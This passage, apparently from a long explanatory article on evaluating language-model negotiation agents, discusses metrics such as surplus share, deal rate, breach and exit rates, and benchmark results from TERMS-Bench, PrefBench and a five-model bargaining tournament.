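| False-agreement rate | Deals in no-deal cases / no-deal cases | 100% | 0% |
| Total gain | Sum over all episodes | 3 | 87 |

The eager buyer ranks first by deal rate, even if we count only the feasible cases, but the firm buyer ranks first by surplus share and total gain. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents TERMS-Bench, reports feasible and no-deal cases separately, because a deal is a success in a feasible case and a failure in a no-deal case.

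### What the averages leave out

The firm buyer's share is 80 percent per deal but 60 percent per feasible case, which is the share per deal multiplied by the feasible deal rate of 75 percent. An evaluator who publishes only the share per deal rewards the agent for dropping every difficult negotiation. A buyer that closed episode 2 at 52 and abandoned the rest would score 96 percent per deal but only 24 percent per feasible case.

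*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which language models run an online shop for a simulated year, ranks bargaining skill by the average over closed deals. The bargaining rates exclude negotiations that the model abandons midway, so the paper also reports how many were abandoned.

Multiplying the share per deal by the deal rate solves this problem only if both figures cover the same deals. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by this product, but they calculate the surplus share only from deals that respect both limits and the deal rate from all agreements. Suppose a buyer closes four feasible cases, three with a share of 60 percent and one at a loss equal to half the surplus. The product is 60 percent, the same as if the fourth deal had also earned 60 percent. Averaging all four shares, including the −50 percent, gives 32.5 percent. This mismatch hardly affects their ranking, because models broke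 their own limits in fewer than 1 percent of feasible cases.

Dividing by the surplus makes cheap and expensive goods comparable, but it exaggerates small price differences when the ZOPA is narrow. In episode 4, paying 99 instead of 98 cuts the eager buyer's share from 50 to 25 percent, which lowers its average over the four feasible cases by 6.25 points. Paying 1 more in episode 1 lowers the average by only 0.625 points. Dividing by a small surplus also magnifies losses, so a price of 110 in episode 4 would count as −250 percent.

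The alternative is to add up the gains and divide by the total surplus, which is 114 in the four feasible cases. The eager buyer then gets 25 percent. The firm buyer's share rises from 60 to 76 percent because the deal it lost was worth only 4. Zhang and colleagues use a ratio of this kind in a version of their test that counts profit in dollars, but a few large deals can determine the result.

Some evaluators measure the price from a point other than the buyer's limit. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) defines "negotiation power" as the distance from the seller's opening ask to the final price, divided by the distance from that ask to the seller's cost. If the bicycle sells at 80 after an opening ask of 95, the buyer's negotiation power is 15/35, or 43 percent. If the seller had opened at 140 and the bicycle still sold at 80,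 negotiation power would be 75 percent, but the buyer's share of the surplus would still be 50 percent. The paper's combined score gives negotiation power a weight of 0.88 and surplus share a weight of 1.01. These weights were fitted to people's choices between pairs of negotiation transcripts, so the score reflects what observers admire as well as what the buyer gains.

### Breaches, exits and timeouts

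The eager buyer's losses in episodes 5 and 6 don't affect its surplus share, because neither episode has a surplus to divide. They raise its false-agreement rate, but that rate counts a loss of 5 the same as a loss of 20. The rate also doesn't show which side breached its limit. With a scripted seller, it is always the buyer, because the seller never goes below its limit. A language-model seller might agree to 95 in episode 5 and lose 10 while the buyer gained 5, so the evaluator has to record breaches for each side.

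An agent can also breach its limit without losing anything. If the firm buyer had bid 103 in episode 5, it would have avoided a loss only because the seller, whose limit was higher, would have refused. Zhang and colleagues count breaches in both offers and acceptances, while Bergemann and colleagues count only agreed prices. Counting offers reveals the fault whether or not the other side accepts.

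Deciding how heavily to penalize a breach is harder. Bergemann and colleagues define its utility as minus infinity. Taken literally, a single breach in a thousand negotiations makes the average minus infinity, so an agent that overpays once gets the same score as one that always overpays. If the evaluator instead subtracts the money lost, a purchase at 101 against a limit of 100 loses 1 and barely changes the average. In Bergemann and colleagues' training reward, the part that depends on surplus is zero after a breach, the same as after walking away. They partly blame this for a smaller model's tendency to accept bad deals after training.

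The right penalty for breaching a limit depends on where the limit comes from. If the buyer could get the same bicycle elsewhere for 100, paying 101 wastes 1. If the buyer's employer has authorised at most 100, an agent that pays 101 has exceeded its authority, and the size of the excess matters less. Reporting the breach rate separately lets readers apply their own penalty. For example, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports how often a seller agrees to a price below cost, in addition to a reward that combines surplus with whether a deal took place.

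The firm buyer left episode 5 and ran out of rounds in episode 6, earning zero both times. Zhang and colleagues record how each negotiation ends and calculate an exit rate, which is how often the agent itself walks away when no deal is possible. The firm buyer's exit rate is 50 percent. This rate distinguishes an agent that recognises an impossible deal from one that stops only because the rounds run out or the other side leaves.

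A higher exit rate is not always better, however, because a buyer with no outside option loses nothing by staying until the deadline when rounds carry no penalty. An agent that leaves every negotiation in the first round would have a perfect exit rate and no deals. The exit rate is informative only alongside the feasible deal rate, and an evaluator who wants to reward early exits should penalize each round.

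### Openings, concessions and estimates

Other measures describe how an agent bargains. Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's opening aggressiveness as its first ask divided by its limit. A seller with a limit of 60 who asks 95 scores 1.58. For buyers, they measure how far the bid falls below the seller's ask and how far it falls below the buyer's own limit. A buyer with a limit of 100 who answers 95 with a bid of 65 is 32 percent below the ask and 35 percent below its limit.

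These ratios depend on the price level. If we add 1,000 to every price and limit, the seller's ratio falls to 1.03, although the seller still claims the same share of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by taking the distance between the opening offer and the agent's own limit, doubling it, dividing by the surplus and capping the result at 1. But the score reaches the cap as soon as the opening offer claims half the surplus, so a buyer who opens at 80 and one who opens at 20 both score 1.

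The concession rate is the fraction of the remaining distance to the limit that an agent gives up in one round. For a seller with a limit of R who moves from an ask of a₁ to a₂, it is

(a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ − R).

A move from 95 to 84.50 is therefore a concession of 10.50/35, or 30 percent. The rate means little close to the limit, because a move from 61 to 60 counts as 100 percent.

Bergemann and colleagues compute the rate only for valid deals, which biases it. Suppose the firm buyer concedes 30 percent per round in its three deals and 5 percent in episode 4. The published rate would be 30 percent, but the average over all four feasible cases would be 23.75 percent. Talks often fail because someone concedes too little, so leaving out failed talks makes stubborn agents look more flexible. Readers also can't tell from these figures whether conceding slowly causes failures.

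*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) counts how often an agent takes back a concession in each negotiation, which the opening offer and average concession don't show. It ignores movements of 0.005 or less, which could come from computer rounding.

The number of rounds is hard to interpret. Bergemann and colleagues treat it as a measure of patience, but a negotiation may end after two rounds because the agent got an excellent price, gave in or walked away too soon. An evaluator can distinguish these outcomes by reporting the number of rounds separately for each.

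To measure how well an agent understands the other side, Zhang and colleagues ask it to estimate the other party's limit as the talks go on. The error is

|estimated limit − true limit| / (highest allowed price − lowest allowed price).

If prices can range from 0 to 200 and the buyer guesses that the seller's limit is 70 when it is 60, the error is only 5 percent of the range but a quarter of the bicycle's surplus of 40. The agent may also ignore its own estimate when it chooses an offer. In their tests, the model with the smallest overall error about the other side earned only a middling surplus.

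*E-Commerce Bench* measures whether agents use what they have learned about a supplier's limit, the lowest price it will accept. Once a scripted supplier has sold an agent a product, its limit can be no higher than the lowest price the agent has paid. The benchmark measures how much more than that price the agent pays when it reorders. The agent doesn't have to state an estimate of the limit, but it may also pay more because the supplier opened higher the second time.

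### Why offers must be separate from talk

These formulas require the evaluator to know which prices were offers and whether the other party accepted one. This is often unclear in conversation. For example, a buyer might write, "I saw one for 70 last week, and 80 would be a stretch," which mentions two prices but may not make an offer. Bergemann and colleagues call this the measurement problem.

Some evaluators have another language model read the conversation and decide whether there is a deal. The judge in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) classifies the buyer's latest message as an acceptance, a rejection or a wish to continue. *METRO* (2026) uses stricter instructions, which count a deal only if the buyer explicitly accepts a specific price and exclude conversations that end with a question or a final offer.

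Conditional offers are particularly hard to evaluate. In an example from *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), the simulated counterpart would agree to $3,000 for a house only after a further inspection. The evaluator recorded a deal and scored it 0.766, on a scale from 0 at $3,895 to 1 at $2,726. The paper warns that this is not evidence of an unconditional deal. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), the program that reads proposals is deliberately instructed to drop conditions. If one party offers to accept one option in return for another, the program records only the option that party would accept.

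The solution is to make offers, acceptances and exits separate actions that a program can read. In the system of Bergemann and colleagues, a model has separate functions for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, quitting and sending a message. Only a price submitted through the offer function is binding, so the buyer can mention 70 in a message without committing to it. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a language model writes the simulated suppliers' messages, but a supplier's acceptance takes effect only if its price is within 0.005 of the one set by the underlying program.

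The evaluator still needs a rule for malformed replies. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), a reply that the program can't repair counts as ordinary talk and can't create a deal. Zhang and colleagues record an unreadable reply as a violation, but their program then accepts the other side's current offer if it is at least as good as no deal. If the seller is asking 95, a buyer with a limit of 100 could therefore get a deal by sending nonsense. Such deals raise the deal rate without showing any skill, so the rate is best read together with the number of violations.

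Structured offers also narrow what the parties can agree on. A buyer filling in a form with only a price field can't offer "80 if the brakes work". Bergemann and colleagues' offer function has a field for side offers, but their utility formula counts only the price, so a free lock wouldn't raise the buyer's score.

### What to compare a score with

A surplus share of 60 percent means little without a standard of comparison. An equal split, as in the Nash solution for the bicycle, is the simplest. By that standard, the firm buyer does well and the eager buyer does badly. But Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers. Even a poor negotiator may get more than half against a scripted seller that concedes easily, and the best possible negotiator may get less than half against a tough one. An equal split is therefore more useful for describing how two agents divided the surplus than for judging how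 well either negotiated.

An equilibrium prediction accounts for the rules and the private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares language models with the equilibrium of a game in which a buyer who knows more about demand bargains with a supplier over a quantity and a payment. The equilibrium predicts both when the parties should agree and on what terms. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They captured almost all of the available surplus, but considerably less once there was a penalty for delay. Liang and Xu treat that penalty as a stress test, since software may lose little by waiting another round.

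An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent may be bargaining better than one that stays at equilibrium. In games with many equilibria, such as the sealed-offer game, the evaluator has to choose which one to measure the agent against.

A negotiating agent should at least beat a simple fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues use buyers and sellers that give up 1, 10 or 30 percent of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. If a language model can't beat them, its ability to read and reason gives it no advantage. A weak rule is easy to beat, so it makes sense to try several concession rates and compare the model with the best one.

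The most demanding standard is the best response to a known counterpart. Suppose a scripted seller with a limit of 60 accepts a bid of x, between 60 and 100, with probability (x − 60)/40, and otherwise waits for another bid. In the last round, a buyer with a limit of 100 maximises

(100 − x)(x − 60)/40.

The best bid is 80, which is worth 10 on average. One round earlier, a refusal still leaves the buyer with an expected gain of 10, so the buyer maximises

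10 + (90 − x)(x − 60)/40.

The best bid is now 75, and the expected gain is about 15.6. With three rounds, the buyer should start at about 72.2 and can expect to gain 19.3.

In the two-round version, a buyer who gains 12 on average gets 30 percent of the surplus but 77 percent of what the best strategy would earn. *E-Commerce Bench* uses a stricter comparison, in which the ideal buyer closes every honest deal at the supplier's limit. No buyer could achieve the resulting gain of 40 here, because this seller never accepts a bid of exactly 60.

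Zhang and colleagues make the same backward calculation for up to ten rounds. Their ideal bargainer knows the formula behind the counterpart's moves but not the counterpart's limit, and revises its beliefs after every move. It also sees signals of the counterpart's mood directly, while the tested agent has to infer them from messages, so the tested agent may be unable to close part of the gap. But the calculation uses a coarse grid of prices and beliefs, and some models told the counterpart's hidden traits did better than this supposed optimum. The method requires a counterpart with a known formula. When the other side is a language model, the evaluator can still use the other three standards or estimate a best response by running many trials.

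## Tests against scripted counterparts

In TERMS-Bench, a test by Zhang and colleagues, a language model plays the buyer or the seller against a program that follows published formulas. In the main test, prices run from 0 to 100 and bargaining lasts at most ten rounds.

### One turn of the scripted seller

Before the talks begin, the program draws three hidden traits for its side: a limit, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Suppose it plays the seller of the bicycle, with a limit of 60, an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance. It sets its first ask a random fraction of the way from its limit to the top of the price range. With the published defaults, this seller opens between about 67 and 87, so the buyer can't work out the limit from the first ask.

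Say the buyer opens at 66, the seller asks 87, the buyer bids 68 and the seller comes down to 80. In round 3 the buyer bids 70. The program first decides whether to accept. It never accepts a bid below 60. For any other bid, the chance of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where

g = 6 × (bid − limit)/100 + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round/10)) + a reaction to the buyer's recent bids.

Here the terms are 0.6, 0.5, −0.905 and −0.005. They add up to 0.19, which gives a 55 percent chance of acceptance.

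If the seller refuses, it makes a counteroffer that gives up a fraction of the distance to its limit. For a neutral seller of the mildest kind, the fraction is

0.12 + 0.28 × urgency − 0.5 × (the buyer's average recent raise)/100.

The buyer has been raising its bid by 2, so the fraction is 0.12 + 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.25, and the ask falls from 80 to 75. The program adds a small random error and then forces the result into the range from 60 to 80, so the ask can never go below the seller's limit or above its previous value. A language model (GPT-5.2) then puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

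The seller can also walk out, but only from round 5 onwards and only if the current bid is below its limit. The chance is then 1/(1 + e^(−h)), with

h = −4.5 + 30 × (limit − bid)/100 + 1.5 × (round − 5)/5.

A bid of 50 in round 7 gives h = −4.5 + 3 + 0.6 = −0.9, which corresponds to a 29 percent chance that the seller leaves.

| Bid | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
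| 50 | 0% | 18% | 29% | 43% |
| 59 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 60 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This seller won't walk away from a buyer who bids 60 or more, even if the buyer never raises its bid. Bidding higher doesn't gain the buyer much either. In round 3, a bid of 61 would have succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a bid of 70. If the buyer repeats 61 in all ten rounds, the formulas give a 99.9 percent chance that the seller accepts at some point, which leaves the buyer with 39 of the surplus of 40. The chance is 96 percent even under the published settings least favourable to the buyer, where the seller is aggressive and heavily penalises a buyer for not raising its bid.

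The test is hard because the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit. If the limit is 65, repeating an offer of 61 never succeeds, and from round 5 it may end the talks.

### Regimes, families and the reference bargainer

Zhang and colleagues use three kinds of situation, which they call regimes. In the overlap regime, a deal is possible. The urgency-shift regime has the same kind of limits, but the counterpart is in more of a hurry, so it accepts sooner and concedes faster. In the no-deal regime, the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) is empty.

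They also vary the counterpart's character. Six "families" share the formulas above but differ in their coefficients and in the tone of their messages.

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weak | Reflect the stance |
| Taciturn | Weak | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect the stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with large random errors in price | Reflect the stance only loosely |
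| Adversarial | Very strong, and 80 percent have an aggressive stance | Always tense and pressing |

The agent doesn't know which family it faces. There are 100 negotiations for each combination of regime and family, for a total of 1,800. The agent buys in half of them and sells in the other half, and in each role it makes the first offer half the time. Every model gets the same 1,800 situations.

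The reference bargainer described earlier, which is given the formulas but not the hidden traits, considers only a short list of possible limits. The paper is unclear about how short this list is. It gives a spacing of 50 between limits, which would leave only two or three in a price range of 100, but its count of about 300 counterpart types implies around 20. The reference bargainer would be easier to beat with the shorter list.

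### Results for 13 models

The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't cover later ones. The table shows a selection of them, along with the fixed rules that concede 1, 10 or 30 percent per offer.

| Bargainer | Surplus share per feasible case | Feasible deal rate | Surplus share per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% |
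| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| 30 percent rule | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| 10 percent rule | 29.0% | 94.5% | 30.7% |
| 1 percent rule | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95 percent of feasible deals, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes them. Doubao closed the most deals of the twelve but earned the least. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, earned less than any of the three rules.

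In the 600 no-deal cases, Qwen3.6-Plus made one false agreement and the other models made none. This result is reassuring but narrow, since the scripted side keeps to its limit and a false agreement therefore requires the model to breach its own. Seven of the 13 models never offered or accepted a price beyond their limit, and two more did so in only one negotiation each. Qwen3.6-Plus did so most often, in 2.1 percent of all negotiations.

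The fixed rules are easy to beat. Nearly every deal the 1 percent rule made came from accepting the counterpart's price, while Claude Opus 4.7 got the counterpart to accept Claude's price in about four fifths of its deals. The script eventually accepts almost any price within its limit, so the way to profit is to offer such prices. A rule that opens far from that limit and barely concedes seldom does so.

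The models also have recognisable styles. As a seller with the first move, GLM-5.1 bargained for five rounds on average and took at least 75 percent of the surplus, while Doubao settled after about two and took 55 percent. Labels for these styles need checking against the numbers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate an "accepter", which drifts towards the other side's price, with a GPT-5.4 seller that had a limit of 17.8, came down from 55 to 34.9 and then accepted 29.72. They put its surplus share at about zero, but the buyer's limit was 29.7, so the seller had taken the entire surplus.

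Difficulty has a large effect on scores that the averages don't show. Zhang and colleagues sort the situations by difficulty into five groups of equal size, with narrower ZOPAs and tougher counterparts in the harder groups. Claude Opus 4.6 won 78 percent of the surplus in the easiest group but only 45 percent in the hardest, where it came fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 51 percent. A firm that expects to haggle over thin margins might therefore choose a different model from the overall winner.

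### The loss from informative messages

Candid and Taciturn counterparts set prices in the same way, as do Expressive and Strategic ones, but only Candid and Expressive counterparts write messages that reveal their stance. All 13 models earned a smaller surplus share from these two families than from their quieter equivalents, even though the extra information should have helped. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, with a median of 4.4, and was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to tone, conceding too much to friendly counterparts and bargaining erratically under pressure.

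The informative families may have received harder situations by chance, because the program draws urgency, stance and opening prices separately for each family. This could explain part of the loss. The fixed rules ignore messages, so they should do equally well in both groups if the situations are equally hard. We calculate from the published results by family that the 10 percent rule earned 3.9 points less from the informative families, the 1 percent rule 3.3 points less, and the 30 percent rule 0.2 points less. Two of these losses are close to the typical loss for a language model. All 13 models bargained in the same situations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

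Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test, switching the messages off and leaving the pricing formulas unchanged. In the overlap regime, Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus rose from 67.0 to 70.6 percent, Grok 4.20's from 58.8 to 63.0, and GPT-4o-mini's from 18.8 to 21.6. Only Grok's change was clearly larger than chance, and the runs without messages were less than half as long. In another set of runs, GPT-5 also did better without messages, at 55.8 percent against 52.2, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. Messages therefore probably reduce the stronger models' share, though the comparison between families is a poor way to estimate by how much.

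### What extra information is worth

A model may earn too little because it misjudges the counterpart, because even a perfect judge would remain uncertain, or because it knows enough and still bargains badly. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues rerun negotiations with information withheld in the normal test. They first give the model the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the counterpart's traits, given everything seen so far. In another run, they reveal the true traits. They express each improvement as a share of the original gap between the model and the reference bargainer.

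| Model | Gap closed by exact probabilities | Further gap closed by the true traits | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed the reference when given the traits, so the figure in the first row is negative. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them, and giving it the actual traits hardly helped.

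The models' own estimates suggest that they judge their counterparts less well than the first column might imply, because the average error stayed flat or grew as the talks went on. However, later rounds include only talks that haven't ended yet, which may be the harder ones to read. Zhang and colleagues point out that better probabilities may have little effect on what a bargainer should do. A buyer who learns that the seller's limit is probably between 50 and 70 still has to decide how much risk to take.

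A second experiment shows which fact matters. It adds information to the prompt step by step, here with messages switched off.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The counterpart's formulas | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| Also its family | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also its urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| Also its limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 gains far more from knowing the seller's limit than from everything else combined. We would expect this from the formulas, since a buyer who knows that the limit is 60 can keep offering 61 and collect about 97 percent of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini was also given the limit but earned only 18 percent, so its weakness is in bargaining rather than in estimating the limit.

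Zhang and colleagues tested whether better instructions would improve the results of GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. They used an automatic prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites a model's instructions based on practice negotiations. On 1,800 new negotiations, the average score rose from 67.4 to 77.6 percent, counting a correct refusal in a no-deal case as 100. This closed 38 percent of the gap to a bargainer with full information. The final instructions still warn that too aggressive an opening might make the counterpart walk away, even though the script doesn't allow that before round 5.

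### Catalogue prices and cash balances

To check that the ranking didn't depend on invented prices, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 11 of the models, using price histories for 831 Amazon products. The allowed price range became much wider, so the typical ZOPA shrank from about 25 percent of the range to about 1 percent. The prompt now named the product and gave its usual price.

The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first and rose from 69.4 to 71.0 percent, while several weaker models fell. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, dropped from 60.4 to 49.2 percent. No model made a false agreement.

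However, this version makes no-deal cases easy to recognise. When a deal is possible, the program sets the seller's limit at or below the product's reference price and the buyer's at or above it. In no-deal cases it does the reverse. If a bicycle's reference price is 80, a buyer with a limit of 100 can tell that a deal is possible, and a buyer with a limit of 60 can tell that none is, before hearing any offer. The clean record on false agreements is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. The catalogue also changes only the prices, and the counterpart follows the same formulas as before, so the high correlation can't show that the ranking would hold against a different kind of opponent.

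Another extension converts prices into profit by having the model buy goods for resale, with fulfilment costs and overheads. Over 192 situations, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed rule earned $48,776. Claude missed 29 percent of the available profit, while the rule missed 50 percent and GPT-4o-mini missed 80 percent. GPT-4o-mini walked away from two thirds of the negotiations, and about a third of the deals it did make lost money.

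In Zhang and colleagues' longest version, a model starts with $100, pays running costs and bargains through 50 consecutive periods. Five models finished with between $380 and $443 on average and never went bankrupt. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, and GPT-4o-mini averaged $21 and went bankrupt in two. Four sessions per model are too few to measure a bankruptcy rate, but the results show how small errors accumulate when the money from each negotiation has to fund the next.

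### PrefBench

A second test from May 2026 had a much less favourable result. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), a language model tries to sell a fixed bundle of options for a Mercedes sedan to a simulated buyer. The model sees the list price, the seller's cost (half the list price) and a rough profile of the buyer, such as age and income band, but not what the buyer would pay. It has five rounds and is explicitly told to maximise profit and not to aim only for immediate acceptance.

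In each round, the simulated buyer calculates its willingness to pay from its hidden tastes and budget, minus an allowance for fatigue. It accepts any price at or below that figure. If the price is higher, it may reject the offer, make a counteroffer or leave, and it becomes more likely to leave as the gap widens. Unlike the TERMS-Bench counterpart, it can leave in the first round.

Lei ran three language models through 7,500 negotiations each, with extended reasoning switched off, and compared them with simple rules. One rule opens at 2.2 times the list price and comes down in equal steps to 1.1 times. Another mostly names random prices.

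| Seller | Deal rate | Average profit | Profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Random rule | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

All three models treated the task as a single offer. Kimi ended every negotiation in the first round, and the other two did so in about 99 percent or more of theirs. A longer prompt warning that cheap immediate deals can reduce profit lowered DeepSeek's average to $4,143. A larger DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on earned $5,232, but in only 100 negotiations, and it also never bargained past the first round.

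The concession rule wins because the simulated buyers will pay far above the list price. If each option is equally likely to appear, the average bundle has a list price of about $13,700 and costs the seller half of that. The profits then imply that Kimi sold at around $11,400, DeepSeek close to the list price, and the concession rule at around $27,000, or twice the list price. A real buyer would go to another dealer and pay the list price. Such an outside option normally caps a reservation price, but the simulated buyer's formula omits it. Pricing near the list price may reflect sound knowledge of how cars are sold, and PrefBench penalises it.

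Both benchmarks tested Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus. In TERMS-Bench, at their highest reasoning setting, each earned about 60 percent of the surplus and easily beat the fixed rules. In PrefBench, without extended reasoning, both did worse than random prices. The reasoning setting may explain some of the difference, but so may the rules they were compared with and the buyers those rules faced. Lei says the PrefBench result does not show that language models are generally poor at pricing.

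### How far the script decides the result

A scripted counterpart is useful because it treats every agent alike. If two language models bargain and the price is poor, the evaluator can't easily tell which was at fault. In TERMS-Bench, only the model under test changes between runs. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the counterparts' average prices in the early rounds were nearly identical across models. They also traced GPT-4o-mini's low score to its bargaining by replaying situations with one fact revealed.

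But the script also determines which behaviour earns the most. Holding firm at a low bid does well here mainly because the seller's chance of accepting rises so slowly with the price. Changing the rule that the seller never walks away from an offer within its limit would alone make little difference. If the seller had a 10 percent chance of leaving after every bid it refused, a buyer who kept repeating 61 would still get a deal 85 percent of the time and gain 33 on average. A buyer who kept repeating 70 would get a deal 90 percent of the time but gain only 27 on average.

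In every family, however, the faster the agent has been conceding, the less the counterpart concedes. An aggressive counterpart in the Adversarial family with an urgency of 0.5 stops moving altogether once the agent gives up more than about 6 per round. The eBay bargainers studied by Backus and colleagues, by contrast, tended to answer a concession with one of their own. An agent tuned to this script would learn to ignore reciprocity, which many human bargainers seem to expect from it.

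None of the formulas takes the agent's arguments into account either, so a buyer who points out a crack in the frame gets the same price as one who sends an empty message. The counterpart also can't take offence, whereas people in the experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues became angrier and more likely to expect failure after high first offers.

The main test also does not reward an agent for leaving a hopeless negotiation early, so exit rates alone are weak evidence of that skill. Claude Opus 4.7 ended only 7.5 percent of its no-deal talks itself, and the counterpart walked out of nearly all the others. GPT-4o-mini ended all of its no-deal talks, but it also failed to close almost half of the possible deals. The version with a running cash balance is a better test of knowing when to leave because it charges the agent for every round.

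Zhang and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their script is unrealistic. They say that they aim for diagnostic control, that real negotiations vary too much for any one simulator to reproduce, and that the script is not an estimate of human behaviour. They also cite research showing that each of its ingredients (first offers, concession patterns, deadlines and walking away) affects real negotiations. They say they intended the exit rule to make persistent offers beyond the counterpart's limit risky while leaving agents free to bargain firmly within it.

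These replies justify including the factors in the script, but not the strength or direction it gives them. The research on concession patterns, for instance, doesn't imply that a neutral seller should accept 61 almost as readily as 70. Users can test agents on their own market by supplying a different product catalogue, and Zhang and colleagues say the framework also allows other counterpart policies. Rerunning the 13 models against a counterpart that returns concessions, or one that rarely accepts a price near its limit, would show whether the ranking depends on how the script handles these factors.

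Neither benchmark has been compared with people. Zhang and colleagues list human studies among the next steps, and Lei proposes checking the simulated buyer's acceptances, counteroffers and exits against those of real buyers. Until someone does this, a high score is evidence that a model can keep to its limit and find a hidden number by making offers, but we don't know whether the same model would get a good price from a person.

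## Tests with language models on both sides

The scripted sellers described above ignore arguments and never sell at a loss. A seller played by another language model can respond to what the buyer writes, but it can also make mistakes. An evaluator who sets both sides' limits can still score every price, but a low price may now result from the buyer's skill or the seller's mistakes.

Two early experiments, with models now long out of date, gave mixed results. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) set the sellers' minimum at 40 and the buyers' maximum at 60, and most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50, in the buyer's favour. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) found that agents sometimes treated their own limit as a target, though stricter instructions almost eliminated this. The tests below use newer models, but all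 of them are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

### A tournament of five models

Bergemann and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The ZOPA was empty for 200 of the listings.

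The seller always posted the first price, and talks could last up to ten rounds. Both sides could look up the good's highest and lowest past sale prices. The prompt included instructions to check every price against the agent's limit, and advice to open ambitiously and make smaller concessions over time. The results therefore partly measure how well each model follows this advice.

| Model | Buyer's surplus share per deal | Feasible deal rate as buyer | Seller's surplus share per deal | Feasible deal rate as seller |
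|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98% | 77.0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 97% | 72.6% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94% | 57.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86% | 57.6% | 95% |

### Sellers pushed below their limits

In the no-deal cases, each model breached its limit as a buyer at most 0.4 percent of the time. Breaches were more common among sellers. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3 percent of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.7 percent, DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6 percent and o3 in none.

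Of the 55 loss-making sales in the tournament, 50 were to one buyer, o3. When o3 was buying, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of the no-deal cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. Each pairing had 200 such cases, so these rates come to 23 and 19 sales. GPT-4.1's overall rate of 2.3 percent across 1,000 cases is also 23 sales, so it never sold at a loss to any other buyer. The same calculation shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't either.

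The counts suggest that sellers had trouble resisting one persistent buyer, o3, which conceded more slowly than any other. Bergemann and colleagues instead read the gap between buyers and sellers as a general difficulty with the seller's role. A breach rate depends heavily on the opponent. Without o3 in the tournament, for example, GPT-4.1 would have had a perfect record as a seller in the no-deal cases.

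### Opening high and conceding fast

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of the remaining distance to its limit each round, more than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best seller, gave up 43 percent. We can apply these averages to the bicycle seller with a limit of 60, assuming Gemini opens at 2.05 times its limit.

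| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ask | 182 | 123 |
| After one concession | 115 | 96 |
| After two | 85 | 80 |
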